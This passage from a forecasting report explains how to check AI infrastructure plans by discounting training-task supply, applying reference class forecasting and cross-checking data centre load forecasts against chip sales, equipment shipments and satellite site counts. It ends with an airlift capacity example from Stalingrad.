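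Like nameplate capacity, a count of tasks therefore overstates the usable supply, so a planner has to reduce it. The shares below are hypothetical, but a developer could measure each one on a sample.

| Test | Share that pass | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | | 100,000 |
| Experts confirm that high scores mean real solutions | 80% | 80,000 |
| The current model succeeds 2 to 70 per cent of the time | 50% | 40,000 |
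| The task teaches something the others don't | 75% | 30,000 |

At $1,000 per task, the developer pays about $3,300 for each usable one. The supply of usable tasks also shrinks as the model improves. If a quarter of them become too easy every three months, the developer has to buy 25,000 new tasks each time to get 7,500 usable replacements. An outside analyst who can't test the tasks could watch prices instead, since a rising price for tasks of the same quality would suggest a shortage.

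No public measurement of this kind exists, so the case that tasks are now the binding constraint rests mostly on interviews and suppliers' own arguments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, saw no bottleneck that would keep progress at Anthropic from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell what that analysis found about data or tasks.

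### Legal access

All these estimates include existing text whether or not developers may use it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that using this text could delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. Epoch AI leaves this text out because training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and because competing companies control the data.

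An owner or a court can also forbid training on public text. A planner should estimate the permitted share separately and record the date and country the estimate applies to, because a ruling or a licence can change it suddenly. If developers lost access to half of the 300 trillion tokens, they would run out of text only nine or ten months earlier at the growth rate in the 2024 forecast. The loss could matter more if it consisted mainly of edited books and journalism. Developers could pay for licences to regain access, and Villalobos and colleagues see strong arguments for paying the people who wrote the text.

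Limited access also restricts the supply of training tasks. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool, while Shopify and Stripe have formed partnerships with OpenAI. Developers can train on a copy of a website instead, but interviewees told Barber and Denain that many copies are too faulty to be useful. A developer can also pay four or five times the usual price for exclusive rights to a set of tasks, which its competitors then can't use.

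## Comparing a plan with how similar plans turned out

Estimates of chips, electricity and training data start from the plan's own inputs, so they leave out whatever the planner didn't foresee, such as a lawsuit or a bankrupt contractor. Reference class forecasting instead starts from a set of similar past projects (the reference class) and counts their delays and overruns, whatever the cause.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first outlined the method in 1979. According to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the psychologists blamed bad forecasts on an "inside view", in which people work through the steps of their own plan and ignore the record of similar ones. As a result, people underestimate costs and completion times and overestimate benefits. An "outside view" starts from the record. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence came from a small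 number of laboratory experiments. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher who studies large projects, later applied their theory to data on real projects.

### The method step by step

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. For each, divide the actual result by the planned one.
3. Sort the ratios and pick the percentile that matches the risk you can accept.
4. Multiply the new plan by that ratio.

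Suppose a utility plans to build a substation for a data centre in 24 months and has records of ten earlier substations. The figures in this table are invented.

| Substation | Planned months | Actual months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 1.00 |
| C | 20 | 21 | 1.05 |
| D | 30 | 33 | 1.10 |
| E | 20 | 23 | 1.15 |
| F | 24 | 30 | 1.25 |
| G | 20 | 27 | 1.35 |
| H | 24 | 36 | 1.50 |
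| I | 30 | 54 | 1.80 |
| J | 20 | 52 | 2.60 |

The median ratio is 1.2, halfway between the ratios for E and F, so the median forecast for a 24-month plan is about 29 months. A developer who will accept only a one-in-five risk of having idle chips for lack of power should use the 80th percentile. Eight of the ten substations took no more than 1.5 times as long as planned, so the developer should allow 36 months.

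The old and new plans have to be on the same basis. If the new plan's 24 months already include spare time and the earlier plans had none, multiplying by 1.5 counts the risk of delay twice.

Counting cancelled projects can change the answer. If the utility also abandoned three substations, only 8 of 13, or 62 per cent, opened within 1.5 times the planned period. Even within 2.6 times the planned period, only 10 of the 13, or 77 per cent, opened. Because the other three were abandoned, no allowance for delay could give the developer 80 per cent confidence.

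Ten projects are also too few, because substation H alone sets the 80th percentile. The British Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) treats 20 to 30 similar projects as enough. Finding that many involves a trade-off between number and similarity. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which narrower classes gave more accurate forecasts, but the forecasts were less reliable because each class contained fewer projects.

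### What the records show

Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester assembled data on 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, including power plants and dams, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). Average cost overruns differ greatly by project type; Cantarelli and colleagues cite 40 per cent for rail, 73 per cent for information technology and 157 per cent for the Olympic Games.

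The average overrun can be much larger than the typical one. The 245 large dams covered in *Should we build more large dams* (2014) overran their budgets by 96 per cent on average, but a few very large overruns account for much of that figure. Adding 26 per cent to the budget would have been enough for half of the dams, and adding 99 per cent would have been enough for 80 per cent of them.

Delays follow the same pattern. The Department for Transport's data measure them from final approval to opening.

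| Type of project | Projects with schedule data | Median delay | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% |
| Information technology | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |

A building due in 24 months would typically open in 25, but the developer would have to allow 40 months to be 80 per cent sure of opening on time.

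These numbers can change as the data improve. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) used 46 rail projects and recommended adding 40 per cent to costs for an even chance of staying within budget. In newer data on 355 projects, the equivalent figure, the median overrun, was 19 per cent, while the 80th percentile hardly moved, from 57 to 60 per cent. Outsiders can't fully check the newer figures because the data are confidential, and the reviewers couldn't replicate the analysis, according to the UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*.

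### The UK Treasury's adjustments

British officials have to correct their estimates for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delivery times and overestimate benefits. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), a public body should base the correction on its own past forecast errors and those of similar bodies. If it has no such evidence, it can use the Treasury's standard percentages.

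HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives a high and a low percentage to add to the planned duration of each type of project. Officials start with the high one, which is the average past error, not a worst case. They then reduce it to the extent that they can show they have dealt with the causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital is expected to take 28 months to build, and adding 39 per cent makes that 39 months. Choosing an experienced contractor, surveying the site and taking other precautions lowers the addition to 30 per cent, which brings the build time to about 36 months.

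The choice of category can affect the estimate more than the precautions do. The guidance lists high-technology facilities among "non-standard" buildings, so the estimate for a data centre planned to take 24 months would start with an addition of 39 per cent, bringing it to 33 months. If the data centre were classed as a standard building, the addition would be 4 per cent and the estimate 25 months. A developer who wants early approval therefore has a reason to describe the building as standard.

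### Whether the method made forecasts more accurate

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Britain, which made the method compulsory for large government projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38 per cent before the rule to 5 per cent after it. Of 39 British transport projects approved under the rule, 62 per cent stayed within budgets that were meant to have a 50 per cent chance of being enough. American planners, who didn't use the method, aimed for a 70 per cent chance, but only 53 per cent of 68 projects stayed within budget.

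The before-and-after comparison is weak. The earlier group covered several kinds of public project and the later one only transport, and Park could include only finished projects. Part of the improvement is automatic, because adding the average past overrun to every budget lowers the average overrun even if nobody gets better at predicting individual projects. British results in fact varied more than American ones, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points against 27. The British success rate could be luck, since 39 projects that each had even odds of success would do at least that well about one time in ten. The American shortfall is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

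Other studies of the method are mostly favourable. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found that it improved cost forecasts for projects including Turkish public buildings, a Ugandan dam and a German railway. In the Turkish study, the method did best before design work began, and ordinary regression did better afterwards. Icelandic road planners had little to gain because their forecasts were already fairly accurate. A long-term study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement, and its author argued that politics shapes the estimates the method is supposed to correct. Sponsors can also submit a lower figure when they know someone will raise it later.

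Correcting a plan to match how similar plans turned out can make planners too cautious. A study of 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank found that such corrections would have stopped some bad projects, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs. On balance, they would not have improved the dams' economic performance. Similarly, a utility that adds a year to every data centre's schedule may build power stations too late for the sites that open on time.

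### Comparing required growth with the fastest on record

Energy researchers use a related test for plans that involve thousands of projects. They compare how fast a technology would have to grow for the plan to succeed with the fastest growth any country has achieved.

Cherp, Jewell and colleagues made this kind of comparison for wind and solar power in the 60 largest electricity markets, which supply 95 per cent of the world's electricity. They measured growth as a share of each country's total supply. If a country that uses 100 TWh a year raises its solar output from 4 to 5 TWh, solar has grown by 25 per cent, but the increase is only 1 per cent of supply. The second measure lets researchers compare a country that has just started using solar with one that already has many panels.

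They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each country's record. Growth starts slowly, speeds up, reaches a maximum and slows as the market fills. For the simplest such curve, the logistic, the maximum is easy to calculate:

fastest annual growth = final share × growth constant ÷ 4

If solar levels off at 10 per cent of supply and its early growth constant is 0.4 a year, its fastest growth is 1 per cent of supply a year.

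| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Average maximum growth, share of supply per year | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Fastest large country | about 1.5% (UK) | about 1.1% (Japan) |
| Fastest country of any size | 2.6% (Ireland) | 1.8% (Chile) |
| World growth exceeded in half of the 1.5°C scenarios | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The averages and scenario figures are from *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), and the researchers give the country records in The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios*. In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, solar would have to grow faster worldwide than it had in any large country. In about a quarter, it would have to grow by more than 3.3 per cent of supply a year, three times Japan's record. Growth wasn't faster in countries that started later, although they could buy cheaper equipment and learn from the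 pioneers.

A record is only the fastest growth so far, and these figures date from 2021. Where growth slowed because a subsidy ended, a new subsidy or cheaper panels could take it past the fitted maximum.

Planners can use the same comparison to check electricity demand forecasts quickly. ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2032 implied that peak demand in Texas would grow by more than 27 per cent a year for six years. Even during the Pacific Northwest's long boom, demand grew only 7 per cent a year. These figures alone would give a planner good reason to doubt the forecast.

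But the test can fail for something that starts small. The computation used in the largest AI training runs had already grown faster than mobile phone use ever did, so treating the growth of mobile phone use as the upper limit would have ruled out growth that had already happened. The test works better for electricity, because data centres are already a noticeable part of a large, slow-growing system.

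### Forecasts that were too high, and forecasts that were too low

Utilities' past load forecasts are an obvious reference class for forecasts of data centre load. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared plans that 12 utilities in the western United States made in the early and mid-2000s with what happened up to 2014. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018) concluded that most of the utilities had overestimated growth in both total consumption and peak demand. The laboratory's earlier report, *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (2016), gives the figures for each utility.

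| Utility | Forecast growth in consumption per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Portland General Electric | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| PNM (New Mexico) | 2.2% | −1.4% |
| PacifiCorp | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| NorthWestern Energy | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Only NorthWestern's forecast was too low. Overestimating growth by 1.6 percentage points a year makes a forecast 17 per cent too high after ten years. Peak demand was harder to predict, and 8 of the 11 utilities that forecast it overestimated its growth.

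Utilities overestimated demand mainly because they expected too much economic growth. They lowered their forecasts after the recession that began in 2008, but kept expecting a quick recovery and kept overestimating. Their construction didn't follow demand closely. As a group, they added roughly the capacity they had planned, partly to replace old plants.

Subtracting 1.6 points from every new forecast would be a mistake, because all 12 utilities went through the same recession and their errors are closer to one observation than to twelve. A finding about industrial customers probably applies more widely. Utilities with more of these customers tended to make larger errors, and some reported that such customers announce when they plan to arrive or expand but rarely warn that they will close or shrink. Data centre developers have the same reasons to announce their plans early and to leave without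 warning.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios projected that annual installations would level off, but installations kept rising. Creutzig and colleagues argued in 2017 that energy models had consistently underestimated solar because they did not capture how quickly it would get cheaper and how much governments would support it. Each expansion of production lowered the price, which increased demand, so a forecast that assumed a nearly fixed price was bound to be too low.

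Cherp and colleagues know the criticism that forecasters underestimate solar, but still conclude that climate scenarios overestimate how fast wind and solar can grow. Both claims can be true, because forecasters can underestimate solar for years while some climate scenarios still require faster growth than any large country has achieved.

AI infrastructure resembles both cases. Chips, like solar panels, are mass-produced and improve with each generation, and Epoch AI's 2024 study underestimated how fast the supply of chips and power would grow. Connection requests look more like the western utilities' forecasts. A planner who applied the same correction to both estimates would therefore push one of them in the wrong direction.

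### Whether AI has any precedent

A plan for AI may still have a reference class even if nothing like the growth of AI has happened before. Project managers often claim that their projects have no precedent either. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) answers that every railway has its own route and ground conditions, but railways are still alike in how often they cost too much and attract too few passengers. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others. That doesn't prove that the belief causes the worse performance, because difficult projects may both seem more unusual and go worse.

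The case for comparing an AI plan with past projects is strongest for the plan's individual parts. People have built substations, factories and gas plants for decades, and ERCOT has measured how late large electricity customers start. Planners can also find comparisons for a technology that nobody has built. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to estimate the cost of fusion power plants from other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

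Data centre projects are a less useful comparison so far. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) found reports of setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, at 12 per cent of 775 projects outside the United States. The true share is probably higher, because developers don't announce every delay and some of the projects were still unfinished. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes construction delays around the world and projects that developers abandoned after friction with local residents, but these cases don't show how common such problems are.

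When a plan is divided into parts that must all be ready, each part needs a higher chance of being on time than the plan as a whole. If a site needs three parts with independent delays, an 80 per cent chance of opening on time requires about a 93 per cent chance that each part is ready. A planner can't reliably estimate the 93rd percentile of delays from ten past substations, and would need more past cases or past projects that needed all three parts at once.

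Old records may also be a poor guide if everyone builds at the same time. A utility that waited two years for a transformer when demand was low may wait four when every data centre needs one. But grid connection records would have been too pessimistic for xAI, which avoided the wait by generating its own power. The planner should start from the record and adjust for evidence about the particular project, such as a transformer already in the warehouse.

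The objection is much stronger for demand. No earlier product shows how much people will pay for AI agents in 2030. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) favours the outside view but accepts that it can miss unprecedented outcomes. Past forecasts can still show how wide the range should be. The records of western utilities and solar power suggest that the range should extend well below the developers' announcements and well above a forecast that assumes growth will soon level off.

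## Checking an estimate against independent evidence

Besides comparing a plan with past projects, planners can test whether forecasts are consistent with each other. They can assume that a forecast of one input is right, work out how much of another input it would require, and see whether anyone could supply that much. If utilities expect 10 GW of new AI data centres and each H100 needs 1.75 kilowatts of facility power, developers will have to install about 5.7 million H100s to use that power. If factories can make only 4 million, the load forecast is too high or some sites will stand partly empty.

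A forecast that passes this check may still be wrong, because developers could install the chips in another country. Failing the check is strong evidence against a forecast, provided that the estimate of supply is sound.

### London Economics' test of American load forecasts

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) applies this test to American load forecasts. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit that has opposed new gas plants, commissioned the study from the consultancy. The client has an interest in the result, since a lower load forecast weakens the case for building such plants. The calculation has four steps:

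1. Add up the data centre forecasts of grid operators, utilities and state agencies covering 77 per cent of the US power market. They rise from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of 57 GW before rounding.
2. Estimate how much power each AI chip adds, including cooling and other equipment. The study uses just over 1,500 watts for a chip sold in 2025, rising about 3 per cent a year to just over 1,750 watts in 2030.
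3. Divide the added load by the power per chip. American sites would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year, or about 35 million in six years.
4. Compare this with world production. The study starts from 3.85 million chips in 2023 and assumes growth of 19 per cent in 2024, 11 per cent in 2025, 10 per cent a year until 2028 and 7.6 per cent after that. Production reaches 7.9 million chips in 2030 and totals about 39 million from 2025 to 2030, enough for 63 GW.

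Utilities' load forecasts would require 90 per cent of the world's added chips. London Economics International considered this unrealistic because the United States accounted for slightly less than half of world demand, and concluded that the utilities were overestimating load.

Several of its choices favoured the utilities. It used the lowest forecast where a planner had published several, and it left out 23 per cent of the market. It also assumed that 59 per cent of the power for computing equipment goes to AI chips. That figure is the bottom of a published range, and it reduces the number of chips needed per megawatt.

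### What chip sales showed

The calculation's supply assumptions were much less generous. The growth rates came from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, including its revenue and wafer capacity, but AI chip production can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its factory capacity. The starting figure of 3.85 million also covered only Nvidia, AMD and Intel, so it left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

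Epoch AI has since published quarterly sales estimates, which add up to about 8.5 million chips in 2024 and 7.7 million in the first nine months of 2025. The table compares those nine months with the study's assumptions for all of 2025. The study's rated power per chip is reconstructed from its other figures, which fit a 700-watt chip in 2023.

| | London Economics, all of 2025 | Epoch AI, January to September 2025 |
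|---|---|---|
| Chips from Nvidia and AMD | 5.1 million, including Intel | 3.6 million |
| Chips from other makers | None | 4.1 million |
| Average rated power of an Nvidia or AMD chip | about 740 watts | about 1,000 watts |
| Rated power of all chips | 3.8 GW | 5.5 GW |

The study's growth rate for Nvidia and AMD was close, since 3.6 million chips in nine months is 4.8 million a year. However, the study omitted the other makers and underestimated how much power new chips would draw. The world bought about 45 per cent more AI chip power in nine months than the study had allowed for the whole year.

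These sales figures are uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90 per cent ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, and the figures for Amazon are the least reliable. Leaving Amazon out still gives 4.8 GW for the nine months. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, so the model's estimates may be too low.

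With the supply corrected, the forecasts that London Economics International rejected would have passed the check. If chip sales continued at the 2025 rate and then grew by 10.7 per cent a year, the study's average, the world's new chips would support about 117 GW from 2025 to 2030. This figure includes the study's own allowance for cooling and other equipment. The 57 GW in the forecasts would take 49 per cent of that. Scaling the forecasts up to the whole country raises the share to about 63 per cent, which is below the 72 per cent of AI computing power that Epoch AI places in the United States.

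Both versions of the test make two simplifications. AI chips rarely all run at full power at once, so a gigawatt of measured load needs more of them than the calculation assumes. But some of the new load will come from ordinary servers, which don't use AI chips. The study's evidence of duplicate connection requests doesn't depend on the chip calculation, so it still holds.

### Grid Strategies' benchmarks

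Utilities' forecasts have risen since the study. *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts* (Wilson, 2026) adds up the forecasts that planners filed with the federal regulator. The total is 166 GW of growth in summer peak demand between 2025 and 2030, with about 90 GW of that from data centres. In the forecasts filed in 2022, the total five-year growth from all sources was only 24 GW.

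Wilson's consultancy, Grid Strategies, compared the 90 GW with two other measures, one projected from chip shipments and the other from data centres scheduled to open by 2029. Those measures gave roughly 60 to 65 GW. RMI reports that Grid Strategies concluded utilities may be overstating growth by 25 GW.

Part of that gap may come from a difference in dates. The schedule runs to 2029 and the utilities' forecast runs to 2030. Growth of 90 GW in five years averages 18 GW a year, so the missing year could account for more than half of the difference between the schedule and the forecast. It would not explain the lower figure from chip shipments.

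The chip-based figure depends on how fast chip supply grows. Under the corrected calculation, 90 GW of growth would take 88 per cent of the world's new chips from 2026 to 2030 if supply grew 10.7 per cent a year, and about half of them if it grew 30 per cent. If sales continued at the rate of the first nine months of 2025, the rated power of AI chips sold that year was about 80 per cent higher than in 2024. A planner who rejects the 90 GW for lack of chips is therefore assuming that growth in chip supply will slow sharply.

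### Berkeley Lab's estimate from equipment shipments

Another approach is to estimate electricity use from the equipment that data centres buy, without using utilities' forecasts. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates how many servers are in service from past and expected shipments, multiplies that number by the average power each server draws, and adds the electricity used by storage, networks and cooling.

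The analysis's central estimate is that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. The analysis then varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom chips, such as Google's | 664 TWh |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
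| AI servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh |
| All the low assumptions together | 521 TWh |
| All the high assumptions together | 843 TWh |

How heavily the chips are used matters more than how many there are, but few measurements of it exist. The central estimate assumes that by 2030 servers answering users' requests will run at an average of 20 per cent of their maximum, because operators install enough of them to meet demand in the busiest hours.

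To compare this estimate with utilities' forecasts, a planner has to convert annual energy into power. The central estimate implies that average consumption will grow by about 47 GW between 2025 and 2030. Epoch AI puts average use at AI sites at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. If average consumption is the same share of peak load, peak load will grow by 59 to 79 GW, which is closer to Grid Strategies' benchmarks than to the utilities' 90 GW. But Smith and colleagues also estimate that sites use about half of their connection capacity, which puts the total connections needed in 2030 at 148 GW, about 95 GW more than in 2025. Two utilities could therefore both accept the laboratory's estimate and still produce forecasts tens of gigawatts apart, if one forecasts peak load and the other adds up connections.

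The shipment data are uncertain even for past years. Smith and colleagues use figures from the research firm IDC, which show just over 7 million AI chips shipped in 2024 for the United States alone. Graphics processors like Nvidia's made up 73 per cent of these, or about 5.1 million, while Epoch AI's data show only 4.3 million from Nvidia and AMD worldwide. IDC may be counting cheaper chips that Epoch AI leaves out.

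Recent forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50 per cent lower than earlier ones, but expected revenue has risen because buyers want fewer, more powerful chips. A forecaster who tracked only the number of chips would have concluded that demand was falling. The current forecast is 19 million chips in 2030, more than twice what London Economics International expected the world to produce.

Forecasts can also be too low. In June 2025, S&P Global's analysts forecast that American data centres would have 58 GW of grid power by the end of the year. They had about 64.4 GW (S&P Global, 2026), and the analysts have since raised their forecast for 2030 from 117 to 183 GW. The 64.4 GW includes cryptocurrency mines. It must be capacity rather than average use, because drawing that much all year would use 564 TWh, more than twice the laboratory's estimate for 2025.

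### Looking at the sites

Shipments and forecasts don't show whether anyone is building at a particular place. Satellite images, permits and company documents often do. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers use them:

1. Find a site through news reports, databases or permits, then confirm it from the air. AI data centres usually have rows of outdoor cooling units, backup generators and a substation.
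2. Follow construction over time. Free, low-resolution images are enough to date land clearing and the completion of roofs.
3. Count the cooling units and their fans on sharper images, and estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so this indicates how much computing equipment the building can hold.
4. Compare the result with permits. An air quality permit lists the backup generators, which often have enough capacity to run the whole site.

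One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model uses these figures to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit gives the water flow through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW. If lighting and power supplies add 10 per cent to the heat from the computing equipment, the building can hold about 191 MW of that equipment.

Few estimates are this accurate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. The researchers had used those same figures to adjust the model, so its errors at new sites are probably larger. They expect 80 per cent of estimates of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Omaha building, if estimated without using its permit, that range would be 137 to 268 MW.

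Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Several kinds of evidence make such mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's Abilene site, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

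Satellite images don't show everything relevant to an estimate. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, and a finished building may still be waiting for chips or a grid connection. Permits describe plans, which owners can change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also says that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately, so outsiders can't easily repeat either analysis.

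### What the site counts show

The IEA also tracks construction by satellite. It counts 93 large AI sites that developers are building or expanding, according to Tom's Hardware. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when complete. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reported 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States.

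Epoch AI's list grows as its researchers add sites, and one version has 96 sites totalling 19.6 GW. The two totals are similar, but the lists follow different rules. Epoch AI includes finished sites and has no fixed minimum size, so some of its sites are below 50 MW. Its researchers estimate that the listed sites hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent, so 19.6 GW is not a world total.

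These counts are most useful for checking estimates of the next two or three years. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of data centres by the end of the decade, about 90 GW of it for AI. The 93 sites have about 33 GW left to build, a little over a third of the AI share. The rest would have to come from smaller sites and projects that developers haven't started. A site due in 2030 may have nothing to photograph in 2026, so the gap doesn't show that the forecast is too high.

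| Method | Known error range | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales (Epoch AI) | Mostly from two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it | Where the chips are and whether they are running |
| Electricity from equipment shipments (Smith and colleagues) | 20% below to 30% above the estimate for 2030 | Changes in investment or technology |
| Power from cooling equipment (Epoch AI) | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases | Sites without visible cooling |
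| Count of large AI sites (Epoch AI) | Covers 30% to 79% of AI computing power | Small or undiscovered sites |

### Announced and built capacity

Site checks are particularly good at exposing announced projects with little or no construction. Fermi America announced a 17 GW data centre at Amarillo, Texas, the largest planned anywhere. In April 2026 the project had no tenant and no buildings, and a satellite tracker run by the research firm Cleanview showed no significant progress since February, according to Energy Central.

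On-site power plants show a similar gap. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers have proposed 70 GW of generation at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* also reports that many on-site gas projects are at an early stage. A planner who subtracts all 70 GW from the load that the grid must serve would be relying mostly on plants that are not yet under construction.

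Sightline Climate, a research firm, tracked 777 data centre projects totalling 190 GW. RMI reports Sightline's estimate that up to half of the projects due in 2026 may not open by the end of that year. JP Morgan's finding that more than 60 per cent of the capacity due in 2027 had not been started also suggests delays. RMI gives no error range for either figure.

Both findings are stronger evidence of delay than of cancellation. With ERCOT's average delay of 220 days, about 60 per cent of projects due at even intervals through 2026 would be unfinished at the end of the year, even if developers cancelled none. JP Morgan's analysis dates from May 2026, when projects due at the end of 2027 still had 19 months left. A small site might still open on time, as xAI's 122-day project did, but a gigawatt campus with no foundations probably would not. Whether a project is late or cancelled matters little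 to a utility deciding what to build for 2027, but it matters a lot to one planning for 2032.

### When agreement between estimates counts

Two estimates that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they could have been wrong in different ways. If each has a typical error of 30 per cent and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 21 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both estimates rely on the same data, the average has a typical error of about 28 per cent, so the second estimate improves accuracy very little.

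Many estimates of AI capacity share data in this way. Epoch AI calculated that its site list has 46 per cent coverage by dividing by its own estimate of chips sold. If that estimate is too low, the coverage looks too high, and scaling up the 19.6 GW would reproduce the error. Epoch AI also usually infers the number of chips at a site from the building's power and its own data on which company owns which chips, so the chip count depends on the sales data even though the power estimate is fairly independent of it. Epoch AI's estimates of how much memory and packaging each chipmaker uses start from the same sales figures, so they can't confirm those figures either.

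Estimates from different organisations can also share sources. S&P Global supplied some of the data for the Berkeley report, so the two are not fully independent. London Economics International took its 59 per cent for AI chips from the Berkeley laboratory's previous report. RMI's 25 GW figure comes from Grid Strategies. RMI also treats JP Morgan's finding as corroborating Sightline's, although JP Morgan and Sightline probably followed many of the same announced projects. A planner can find such links by tracing each number back to whoever first measured or assumed it, and can then count estimates with the same origin as one.

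EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) comes closer to a separate check on the Berkeley estimate. It starts from data centres that are operating, under construction or announced in each state, and projects that they will use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity by 2030. Smith and colleagues start from equipment and get 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. An error in IDC's chip shipment data or a duplicate announcement in EPRI's list of sites would therefore affect only one of the estimates. But developers announce sites and order chips in response to the same expectations about AI, so a fall in investment would make both estimates too high.

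## Misjudged capacity in airlifts, power stations and telecommunications

In November 1942 the head of the German air force promised to supply an encircled army of about 250,000 men by air. In June 1948 the American military governor in Germany doubted that aircraft could supply the 2 million people of West Berlin. Both men were wrong, in opposite directions. One formula is enough to check both judgements:

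tons delivered per day = aircraft × availability × flights per day × load

Availability is the share of aircraft fit to fly, and flights per day means the round trips that each available aircraft makes.

### Stalingrad, 1942–43

On 20 November 1942, as Soviet forces closed in on Germany's Sixth Army at Stalingrad, Hans Jeschonnek, chief of the air staff, assured Hitler that aircraft could supply the army. Hayward (1997), in *Stalingrad*, found that Jeschonnek had made no detailed calculation and expected the encirclement to be brief. Jeschonnek relied on the precedent of Demyansk, where German aircraft had supplied 100,000 trapped men for several months the previous winter.

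Scaling up the Demyansk airlift would have shown the problem with supplying Stalingrad by air. The men at Demyansk needed 300 tons a day, and the air force had to commit almost 500 Ju 52 transport planes to keep about 150 flying. Stalingrad had two and a half times as many men, so delivering 750 tons a day by the same methods would have taken about 1,250 planes. The whole German air force had only about 750 Ju 52s. Soviet aircraft had also hardly interfered at Demyansk but were much stronger at Stalingrad.

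The army first asked for 750 tons a day and soon reduced this to 500. Kurt Zeitzler, chief of the army general staff, put the absolute minimum at an average of 300 tons a day. Because aircraft could not fly every day, they would have to deliver about 500 tons on each day they flew.

A Ju 52 carried about 2 tons. *Facts of the Stalingrad airlift* assumes that each available aircraft could make one or perhaps two flights a day, and that 30 to 40 per cent of the aircraft would be available. At 35 per cent and one flight a day, delivering 500 tons a day would have taken about 710 aircraft. The local air fleet had 47 Ju 52s on 24 November, when Hitler ordered the army to stay and promised 100 more. Those 147 aircraft could be expected to deliver about 103 tons a day (147 × 0.35 × 1 × 2).

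The airlift delivered an average of 117 tons a day over 71 days, in 4,487 flights, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Luftwaffe's Stalingrad Airlift*. That was 39 per cent of Zeitzler's minimum. The close match with 103 tons is partly luck, because bombers also carried supplies and the fleet's size kept changing. But the formula gives the right order of magnitude using figures that German officers had at the time.

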